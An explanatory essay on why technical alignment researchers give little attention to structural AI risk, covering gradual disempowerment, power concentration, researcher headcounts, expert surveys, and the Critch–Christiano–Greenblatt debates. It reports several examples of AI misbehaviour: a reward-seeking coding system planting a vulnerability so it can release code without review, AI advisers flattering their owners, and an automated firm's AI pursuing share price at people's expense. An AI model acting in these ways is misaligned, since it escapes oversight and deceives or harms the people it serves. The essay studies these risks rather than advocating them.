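# Why technical alignment researchers often deprioritize structural AI risk

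## What is structural AI risk, and how does it differ from misalignment?

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems. Changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not prevent such harm. In misalignment, an AI system acts against the intent of the people it should serve, and engineers can look for this fault in a particular system. Structural harm can occur even when every system does what its owner wants, because it comes from competition, incentives or institutions. Technical AI safety researchers have mostly studied misalignment, and they disagree about whether structural risk deserves more of their time.

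### Technical alignment research

Technical alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. Some of its vocabulary comes from economics, where a principal is a person or organization that delegates a task to an agent. Economists have long studied how a principal can get an agent to pursue the outcomes the principal wants. An AI developer also has to supply the agent's goals, so *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) treats AI alignment as in some ways more fundamental than the problem economists study.

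Much alignment research consists of finding a specific fault in a model and training it away. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do this for ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The agents proposed training methods, applied them to a model and scored the results on public benchmarks. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours for the same task.

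AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ alignment teams. University groups, government institutes and nonprofits such as Redwood Research do similar work. The UK AI Security Institute also runs an international grant fund, which aims for AI that is beneficial, reliable and under human control, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project* page. In 2026 the institute announced the fund's first 60 grants and put total support at £27 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, and other backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

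### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019, most discussions of AI risk divided it into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person uses a working system to cause harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, either the system's failure or the person's misuse of it. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation in which everyone acts.

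Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated structural risk with the railway system of 1914. On one disputed account of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize. The trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them, yet they may have helped to start and widen the war. Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for such cases, the cause is structural if changing any one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. They compared the situation to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to know why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

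AI and the structures around it affect each other. AI can change a structure, for instance by helping states track each other's missile submarines. A government that fears losing its deterrent has reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its motives are defensive and no AI system takes part in the fighting. Existing structures can also make AI more dangerous. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, although it had detected the person early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, and an oversensitive brake would have made the car look worse than its competitors.

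Six years later Dafoe was among the authors of a Google DeepMind research plan that turned the perspective into a category. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divided AI risk into four areas:

- misuse, where the user is the adversary;
- misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend;
- mistakes, where the system causes harm without recognizing it;
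- structural risks, which come from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems, and which no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented.

The DeepMind team left structural risks out of the scope of its plan, and it defines them more narrowly than the 2019 essay does. In the Uber crash, one engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have saved the pedestrian, so the crash itself arguably doesn't count as structural under DeepMind's definition, although the pressures behind it were structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. Shah and colleagues allow for such mixed cases, and say that their four areas overlap and do not cover everything.

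Official documents often use the word "systemic" instead of "structural". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence commissioned by governments, groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classifies losing control of an AI system as a malfunction, and effects on the labour market and on human autonomy as systemic risks.

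### A small case: cover letters

An online job market shows how good tools can together produce a bad result. On Freelancer.com, clients post one-off jobs and workers bid for them, attaching a short cover letter to each bid. Before AI could write these letters, tailoring one to the job took effort, and Galdin and Silbert found in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) that more capable workers put in more of it. Employers could therefore learn something about a worker from a well-tailored letter. They valued this information enough that a letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250.

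In April 2023 the platform gave workers on its higher membership plans a button that produced a tailored letter in one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) follows more than five million applications before and after the change. Having the tool seems to have raised an individual worker's chance of a callback by about 5%, though that estimate is fragile. Across the market, the correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%. It also fell for letters that workers had written without the tool, because employers could not tell which were which. Employers gave more weight to reputation scores instead, which may favour established workers over newcomers.

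Galdin and Silbert estimate the loss by simulating the same market with letters that carry no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5%, and the combined gain to workers and employers falls by 1%. However, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the months after the real launch, so the harm is modest and some of it appears only in a simulation.

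The case is useful because the writing tool has no defect to fix. It does what the worker wants, and a version that followed the worker's wishes more closely would only write a better letter. A worker who stops using it probably gets fewer callbacks and does nothing to restore employers' trust in everyone else's letters. The case is close to what economists call a coordination failure, an outcome that nearly everyone involved dislikes but no one can avoid by acting alone. It is not a pure example, because the weaker workers gain.

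### One principal or many

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) classifies delegation to AI by whether it involves one or many humans and one or many AI systems, which gives four combinations, from single/single to multi/multi. Single-single alignment, which researchers also call intent alignment, is the alignment of one AI system with one person or organization. A company or a ministry can count as a single principal if it is well enough organized to act as one. Single-single alignment covers, for example, whether a writing tool produces the letter that its user wants. What happens to hiring when every applicant has such a tool depends on many systems serving many principals.

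Critch and Krueger argued that a single/single arrangement involving a powerful AI system would not last. Outsiders would want some control over the system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators would also have commercial reasons to sell copies, and rival laboratories would try to reproduce its capabilities. The predictions about copies and rivals have come true. Several companies now sell comparable systems, and according to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using the leading ones every week by February 2026.

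Settings with many systems and many principals may not need a technical solution of their own. Critch and Krueger began with the hopeful view that people might coordinate by ordinary political means, as they did with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which banned ozone-destroying chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They contrasted this with the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they blamed on the interaction of competing firms' trading algorithms. They did not claim to know which precedent was the better guide, but argued that it would be wise to prepare anyway. Most technical research on catastrophic AI risk at the time concerned the single/single case, which they thought might be because it was still hard to get a system to do what even one person wants.

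The two vocabularies largely overlap. Shah and colleagues say they would classify most harms from multi/multi alignment failures as structural risks.

### Gradual disempowerment

The cover letters involve a small loss in one market. Gradual disempowerment is the same kind of process on the scale of a civilization, in which economies, states and cultures stop serving people as AI replaces the human participation they depend on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made the case for this risk in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. A version appeared that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

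Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why large institutions serve people at all, however imperfectly. One reason is that people steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and so have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. The researchers think we underrate this second influence because no one has seen institutions without it.

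AI could remove the economy's need for human labour. For over a century, about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, most of that money will no longer go to workers, and firms will produce what whoever or whatever has the money wants.

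States have depended on their citizens to pay taxes and to staff their armies and police, and those staff can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income. Such governments need less from their citizens and can keep the loyalty of elites and the military by distributing wealth. A state funded by taxes on AI companies and policed by machines would need its citizens even less.

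The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so those that ruined the people who held them tended to die out too. AI systems that produce and pass on culture would remove that limit.

Competition explains why people might knowingly let this happen. A firm that kept humans in charge of every decision would lose business to one that did not, and a government would face similar pressure from rival states. Losing influence in one domain also makes it harder to keep in the others. The state could, for example, tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would move the problem from the economy to politics. Citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them, while companies that had grown rich on automation spent money to influence policy and public opinion.

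People might stay wealthy by today's standards while their share of influence shrank. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to meet basic needs.

This argument is a chain of reasoning supported by historical analogies of uneven strength. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, though it was already one before the oil came. The argument also assumes that AI will become a better substitute for people in nearly all cognitive work, whereas earlier machines took over particular tasks and people could move to others. If that assumption is wrong, institutions will still need people and much of the argument will no longer hold.

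### AI takeover and power concentration

An AI takeover is the seizure of control by misaligned AI systems that seek power. Shah and colleagues sketch how one might begin. In their example, developers reward a coding system each time its work goes into use, and it learns to pursue that reward instead of writing good code. Once it has wider permissions and less supervision, it plants a vulnerability that lets it release code without review. The harm comes from that particular system, and training or containing it properly would prevent it. In gradual disempowerment, human influence can decline even if every AI system follows its instructions and none deceives people or plans the outcome. The two risks can still interact, since commercial pressure to skip safety work, like that at Uber, would make a takeover more likely.

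Kulveit and colleagues distinguish gradual disempowerment from power concentration by who ends up in control. In power concentration, a small group gains extreme power through AI while everyone else loses it. Gradual disempowerment could leave no human in control, not even the rich and powerful.

Researchers differ over whether power concentration is itself a structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed monopolistic markets as a structural effect of AI, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts power concentration under systemic risks. Shah and colleagues discuss AI's tendency to concentrate power under misuse, since a bad actor who can automate needs fewer human helpers, but they list the entrenchment of dictatorships under structural risks. Their own definition suggests that the classification depends on how power becomes concentrated. A change in one general's behaviour would prevent him from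 using AI to stage a coup, but replacing the chief executive of the largest company would change little if AI gives that company an ever-growing advantage.

The count of people working on structural risk is higher if it includes those who study coups and monopolies. Whether these problems are classed as structural also affects what one can expect from alignment, because an AI system that faithfully obeys its principal will not seize power for itself, but it will help a principal who wants to seize it.

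## How little do alignment researchers work on structural risk?

In September 2025, fewer than 5% of people at technical AI safety organizations were in a group that worked on structural risk or a closely related topic. More generous counts put the share between 6% and 10%. Yet leaders in the field say power concentration deserves more work, and experts from a wider range of professions rank several structural problems among the most severe risks from AI.

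### Headcounts

The low figure comes from a public headcount of 70 technical AI safety organizations. They had 645 full-time equivalents, a unit in which two half-time researchers count as one, and 620 of these were at organizations that were still active. The compiler found the organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, estimated staff numbers from their websites, and gave each organization one research category. No category has the name "structural risk". These five entries come nearest to it:

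| Organization | Category in the headcount | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer's research group | Multi-agent alignment | 8 |
| Softmax | Multi-agent alignment | 3 |
| Formation Research | Lock-in risk | 2 |
| PIBBSS | Interdisciplinary | 5 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) | Interdisciplinary | 5 |

They add up to 23, or 3.6% of the 645. Organizations in the interpretability category, which study the inner workings of models, had 122, and those in the evaluations category, which test what models can do and how they behave, had 100.

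The 3.6% may be too high, because research on many AI systems is not always research on structural risk. Conitzer's group uses game theory to study how AI agents might cooperate, and much of that work concerns the design of the agents. PIBBSS brings in researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences to work on a range of alignment topics. ACS more clearly belongs in the table. Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, works there, and the group's founding statement, *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, criticized working on one alignment problem as if it were separate from the others. Its example was research that tries to align the first powerful AI system with its creators and assumes the system will then sort out politics. The founders thought it quite likely that the problems interact strongly. Without the two interdisciplinary groups,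 the total falls to 13 people, or 2%.

There are better reasons to think the figure is too low. Each organization gets one category, so all 40 people in Anthropic's entry count as interpretability researchers, although the company also has a team that studies AI's effects on society. David Krueger co-wrote both ARCHES and *Gradual Disempowerment*, but his group of 15 is categorized under reinforcement-learning safety. Counting all 15 as structural would raise the share to 5.9%, though this surely overstates the group's structural work, since it has several interests. Also counting the three people at the Meaning Alignment Institute, who want AI to fit into good human practices and institutions, would bring the share to 6.4%.

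The headcount also omits people. It lists 10 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group, but one of the center's members put the number at about 18. The same researcher pointed out that the list leaves out many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without using the label. These omissions could raise or lower the structural share. The list also counts Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other, but removing either entry leaves the share below 4%.

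A further 489 full-time-equivalent staff worked at 45 organizations working on policy, governance and advocacy. Some of these staff study structural risk, so the subject is less neglected in the wider AI safety field than among technical researchers.

The headcount doesn't show why people made these choices. An interpretability researcher counts the same whether they read *Gradual Disempowerment* and found it unconvincing, found it convincing but had no idea how to help, or took the job because it was the one on offer.

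### Research agendas

A second count starts from research agendas instead of organizations, which avoids giving each employer a single label. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorted a year of papers and blog posts, through November 2025, into about 70 agendas. For most agendas, it estimated how many people were involved.

Six agendas appear under the heading "Multi-agent first", with estimates ranging from 5 to 15 people. The total is between 40 and 65, which would be 6% to 10% of the 645 in the headcount. The comparison is loose because the two lists use different boundaries for the field and the total counts some people more than once, such as Conitzer and Critch, who each appear under three of the six agendas. Capability evaluations and red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to find their weaknesses, each had more than 100 people.

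Most of the six agendas are also only loosely related to structural risk. Two would base an AI system's values on human institutions or on something like a social contract. Two more develop theory and tools for situations with several AI systems, and another asks whose values AI should follow. The closest is "Aligning what?", which treats markets, cultures and AI-assisted institutions as things that people could align in their own right. Arb Research estimated that 5 to 10 people work on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* is listed under the agenda about whose values to follow, which is odd because the paper is about institutions that stop needing people.

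Counting papers gives a similar result. The six agendas contain 62 entries, about 8% of the roughly 800 links in the review, though a few papers appear in more than one agenda. The entries are also not fully reliable, since a reader from AE Studio found that the review had listed three of the company's outputs under titles that did not exist.

Arb Research deliberately left out policy, misuse and what it called "resilience and indirect risk", so its review excludes some structural work. The reviewers also said that they mostly capture work on problems clear enough to write a paper about. If people are still working on structural risk mainly through private documents and conversations, both counts will understate the amount of work. Even so, it would take more than 40 extra people to bring the 23 in the headcount up to a tenth of the field.

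### What people in AI safety say matters

Views have long been more varied than the headcounts suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reported on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked how AI would most likely cause an existential catastrophe, seven gave some version of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly argued against that story. A smaller number took a structural view.

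Krueger told McLean that the underlying problem was the world's inability to coordinate, and compared AI with climate change, where decades of scientific agreement had not produced effective action. Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and the chance of a permanent, extreme concentration of wealth and power at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, worried that AI agents that could not follow social and legal rules would destroy the trust that banks and courts depend on.

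These concerns had little effect on which research the group favoured. The most popular direction was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what a neural network is doing, with six votes in favour and two against. The other favourites were evaluations and governance research. Governance could include structural problems, but the two technical favourites both examine individual models. McLean chose interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion and had nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old and influential organization especially worried about takeover, so the seven-person count probably understates how common the takeover story was.

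A larger survey soon afterwards asked about specific lines of technical work. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 research areas, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. The respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on two statements:

- Importance: solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage.
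- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

An area's "promise" is the product of its two average scores, with a maximum of 25. Forecasting which new abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, with 21.25. Measuring and evaluating multi-agent systems ranked seventh and multi-agent security eighth, both with a little over 18. Research on safety and unexpected behaviour when agents interact ranked eleventh, and every multi-agent area on the list was in the top 30.

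Based on these results, technical researchers seem to take the interaction of many AI systems seriously and to think they could make progress on it. Eight other areas scored high on importance but too low on tractability for a two-year, $10 million effort. All eight concerned either security engineering, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, or a deep understanding of how models work, and none was a multi-agent area.

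I would not put much weight on the exact ranks. The survey asked people to rate only areas they had expertise in, and six or seven people scored each of the three multi-agent areas above. Some of them presumably work on these areas and think well of them. The larger problem is that O'Brien and colleagues deliberately excluded governance and sociotechnical research, so respondents could not rate the importance of gradual disempowerment against that of interpretability.

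By February 2026, a survey had directly covered a structural risk. The respondents were attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. Not all were technical researchers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

The organizers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more):

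- AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the strongest support. Its average was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 said "more" or "much more".
- "Better futures" work, which aims at a good long-term future as well as the avoidance of catastrophe, averaged +0.51.
- Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Respondents who put an even chance on human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for it, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer.

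They could also pick up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. The most common choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14. In memos written for the meeting, attendees broadly agreed that power concentration and authoritarian lock-in could matter as much as alignment and were getting far too little attention.

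This is good evidence of concern about power concentration, but weaker evidence of concern about structural risk in general. Some human takeovers, such as a general's coup, would not count as structural, and the published scores do not include a separate score for gradual disempowerment.

One critic of the survey argued that the organizers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas that represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. The reading list had also included memos in favour of more work on human takeover, so the answers might have reflected the meeting's influence on attendees. An organizer replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

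Another critic listed groups that the survey might have underrepresented, including academic machine-learning researchers and people who work on multi-agent and sociopolitical safety. If the second group was missing, the survey may have understated support for work on structural risk.

The wording is also ambiguous. Some respondents may have wanted more work on every problem, while others may have imagined a fixed budget in which more for one problem means less for another. One respondent explained that their answers mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected. Respondents who voted for more work on power concentration therefore don't necessarily consider it a bigger problem than misalignment or plan to change jobs.

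A separate poll at the same summit asked for a direct ranking of where people would assign one very capable person who could work on anything, though only 16 people answered. AI-enabled concentration of power came first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. The governance of a world with advanced AI tied for third with AI's effects on knowledge and decision-making. The person who ran the poll guessed that AI safety still received 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled labour as work on power concentration. With a gap that large, people can favour shifting resources to work on power concentration and still expect most of the field to stay where it is.

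### Researchers and experts outside alignment

Most AI researchers do not work on alignment, and they have different worries from those who do. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 people who had recently posted AI papers online. They asked respondents what single thing worried them most about AI and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand.

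| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Jobs came up more often than alignment, and power concentration and inequality came up about as often as alignment. In that sense the wider profession gives social and economic effects more weight than the alignment field does. But the worry closest to gradual disempowerment ranked near the bottom, with about one answer in a hundred, so alignment researchers are not ignoring a danger that preoccupies their colleagues elsewhere.

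The survey's answers were also old by the time it was published. Respondents answered in June and July 2024, half a year before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. Only about 8% of the people invited took part, and the survey asked them for just one worry, so we learn little about their second or third.

Experts who had to assess every risk on a list placed structural problems much higher. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote, and can then revise their answers. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included university researchers, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk managers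 from banks and other large companies.

The experts estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be over the next five years if organizations and governments carried on as they were. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that pushes companies or states to release unsafe systems, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. Power centralization was also in the top five, along with false information, and weapons and cyberattacks.

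The panel then considered a world in which governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. It still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, including power centralization and the combination of inequality and unemployment. Competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 10% or less. The experts apparently thought that ordinary measures would do more to reduce the risk from racing than the risks from concentrated power and wealth.

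"Catastrophe" here covers a million deaths but also $100 billion in financial losses, which is a much lower bar than the permanent loss of human influence. The category of dangerous capabilities includes harm from misaligned systems, so the ranking is not evidence that the panel considered misalignment a minor risk. But it does show that when people from many professions have to consider structural risks one by one, they rate some of them as highly as the risks that technical safety researchers usually study.

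### Signs of change in 2026

All five groups in the first table started in 2022 or later, and two of them, Softmax and Formation Research, started in 2025. New groups are common in technical AI safety, which was growing by about 21% a year, but organized technical work related to structural risk is young even by the field's standards.

The 2025 headcounts may already be out of date. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, three to four times the entire technical headcount for 2025. The estimate isn't broken down by subject, but if even 2% of the fellows chose structural risk, they would outnumber the 23 people in the table.

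Official research priorities now include some work on structural risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is an international statement of what AI safety researchers should work on. Its digital edition, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), has a chapter on societal resilience, which covers monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, incident response, and infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. A companion report on managing the risks of agents includes multi-agent stability among its principles.

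That companion report mostly deals with agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused. It calls the governance of many interacting agents a pressing challenge, and says that even if developers followed all its principles, harm could still spread through society to people who had nothing to do with an agent's operation. It offers no controls for that kind of risk yet and only calls for more empirical research.

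## Would solving alignment also solve the structural problems?

Several prominent alignment researchers think that solving alignment would largely solve the structural problems too. They argue that if people had AI systems that worked faithfully for them, those systems would warn them that they were losing control and help them keep it. This is a strong reply to the idea that all of humanity could drift into powerlessness without noticing. But aligned systems would give much less protection to people who own little and hold no office. The argument also depends on aligned systems serving people and not just institutions, and on their costing little more to use than misaligned ones.

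### The production web

In 2021 Andrew Critch, who had co-written ARCHES the year before, published a set of stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or AI system causing it. In the main story, a breakthrough lets companies automate management. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, and soon nearly all companies have automated. The automated companies trade quickly with one another, and new software takes over engineering and other jobs. These companies form what Critch called a "production web", which can run without input from companies outside it.

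For a while people enjoy very cheap goods. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it, and regulators can't keep up. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

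Critch retold the story with engineering automated before management, and again with banks that adapt for longer. The ending didn't change because the competitive pressure to produce remained. He called this a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that leads to the same result whichever company or AI system takes each step. His example was a group walking to a restaurant, where it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave it. Similarly, he argued, aligning or shutting down one AI system might not stop a harmful process, and might even be harder than changing the structure around it.

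He gave at least a 10% chance to a scenario this century in which two or more cultures compete by giving up control of their technology until humanity dies out. He gave at most about a 3% chance to a single power taking over the world.

### Would an aligned firm let its owners die?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replied that Critch had described ordinary misalignment, because the management software was not pursuing its users' goals. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made the same point about shareholders. He said that a firm whose AI served its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could, and he asked at what point it would start using its resources against their interests. He argued that if food and oxygen were running short, the firm would work as hard to secure them as it did to secure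 electricity, and that an aligned AI chief executive that saw a catastrophe coming would tell the board.

Critch answered that by then the board would have given up such meetings. At first the automated chief executive checks its decisions with the board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch regarded this AI as highly, though not perfectly, aligned.

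Christiano thought it was plainly misaligned for an AI to keep its owner content from day to day while moving further from what the owner really wants, and he considered this a central example of what alignment research should prevent. Another participant suggested that the disagreement depended on how much work a check-in takes. The system would have only a slight fault if a small team could correct it in a couple of days, but Christiano's description would be more accurate if correcting it took a large part of the effort that went into training it.

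Another objection was that managers commonly try to raise a company's share price, which is not the same as benefiting its shareholders. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives, by exploiting a shareholder who is also a locked-in customer, or by ruining a competitor that the shareholder has also invested in. An AI that faithfully pursued the share price would do all three. Christiano's argument therefore holds only if the AI serves the shareholders' interests as a whole.

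Carl Shulman, another researcher in the debate, moved the argument from companies to governments. By his figures, China and the United States with its NATO allies and Japan produced roughly 40% of the world's output, and the AI industry was even more concentrated. These powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Shulman argued that if their leaders had AI advisers that would not lie about an approaching extinction, the leaders would act to save their own lives. These countries were also rich enough to accept a large loss and still stay ahead of smaller competitors.

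Shulman thought reasonably effective alignment of this kind would remove a large majority of the risk. He thought the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but probably wouldn't. The situation would also change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them.

### The argument returns in 2025

When Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research referred back to Kosoy's and Christiano's replies. He doubted that this kind of failure was plausible if developers could align each AI system with their intentions at little extra cost. He expected people to ask AI systems what would happen under various ways of governing a company or country, and to reject any that would cause humans to lose all their power.

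*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* takes nearly the opposite view. It treats the loss of human control as the baseline outcome even if every AI is aligned with its user and developer, because people will voluntarily give AI systems more and more power. It considers humans unlikely to survive long afterwards.

Three of the paper's authors answered Greenblatt. Kulveit argued that AI systems would mostly serve institutions, and that institutions are much less aligned with people than they seem. David Krueger expected anyone who stopped to consult and reflect to fall behind competitors. David Duvenaud granted that alignment with designers' intentions might be enough, but said the main question was how hard it would be to coordinate.

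Greenblatt replied to Krueger that shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their own power. He expected this self-interest to be enough for some of them to succeed, even if they never reached an agreement with their rivals. Corruption and coercion waste resources and shift power among people, but he saw no reason why they would shift it to machines.

The case for sufficiency in the two debates consists of four claims:

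1. People have AI advisers that are truthful and work for them.
2. They ask these advisers where events are leading.
3. They act on the answers.
4. They can coordinate to avoid a bad outcome, or they don't need to because each can protect their own influence separately.

If all four are true, people with wealth or office should not lose everything by accident.

### Who the advisers work for

Kulveit objected that a ministry's AI will be loyal to the ministry. Replying to an essay by Tom Davidson, a researcher who defends much of Greenblatt's position, he gave the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from customs collectors who began work around the 13th century. The king once had a large say in the taxes and could spend the money. The authority still collects in his name, but he now has almost no say in what it does. A government AI could similarly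 act in a president's name while serving the state, with human officials approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expected both the state and its citizens to resist that.

Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. Another participant pointed out that kings had not lost their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and James II was deposed, so the precedent looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of influence. That criticism of the example is fair, but the example also undermines the idea that good advice is enough, since these kings knew that others were taking their power and still couldn't stop it.

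Greenblatt accepted part of the objection. He agreed that people would be in trouble if developers aligned every AI with something like a nonprofit's mission statement. Duvenaud described a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI while factions argue over whether its written principles should favor world peace or put the country first. They give it a muddled mixture of both, keep competing to edit it, and end up with an AI that promotes the growth of one power structure while everyone else is permanently on the margins. Greenblatt agreed that an AI aligned with a target so far from humanity's interests could cause an existential problem. His argument therefore depends on a political choice about whom AI serves as well as on technical success.

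Companies would also have to offer truthful advisers. Davidson sketched a future in which AI companies know how to build truthful systems but sell flattering ones, because customers prefer them and honest systems make the companies look bad. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely to be a large risk. AI has to be truthful where people can check its answers, which might make it truthful elsewhere, and employees at AI companies would want honest systems for their own use.

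According to *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found patterns that undermine users' autonomy, and the potential for such harm is apparently increasing. We can learn something from this early evidence about how people use chatbots now, but little about whether a head of government would have an honest adviser in a crisis.

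An honest adviser can also be wrong. In the 2021 debate, one participant imagined leaders who hand military decisions to AI systems they wrongly believe are competent. The systems sincerely recommend automatic threats of retaliation, something triggers the retaliation, and the war moves too quickly for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely to such incompetent systems, and expected an AI that powerful to be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. The other participant replied that leaders might see a system do well in many fields and assume it was good at this one too.

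### Advice that people don't want

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, was undecided about Greenblatt's argument and set out both sides. The pessimistic side rested on what he called a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that if people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences will not create it for them. Someone may want to be safe in 20 years, but may also want to keep a cherished belief, avoid a quarrel or not think about an unpleasant subject. An AI that respects those immediate wishes is still following the person's preferences, even if the person ends up miserable or dead. Byrnes therefore rejected the inference he saw in Christiano's argument that an AI must be misaligned if its owner ends up badly off.

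Developers could instead build AI that gives more weight to the preferences people would endorse after careful thought. Byrnes saw this as a real improvement, but the wisdom would then come from the developers. The AI would be changing its users by design, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that humans stay in control. People who were not yet wise would also have to choose such a system over one that told them what they wanted to hear.

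In his reply to Davidson, Duvenaud agreed that truthful, aligned advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asked why political leaders today so often appoint bad advisers or listen to them. Greenblatt could accept that many people would be deluded, but he did not believe that very powerful people would fail to ask for any advice until the organizations they ran had already deceived them. That seems right for a chief executive whose own position is at stake, but it is less reassuring for the public, whose interests the chief executive may not share.

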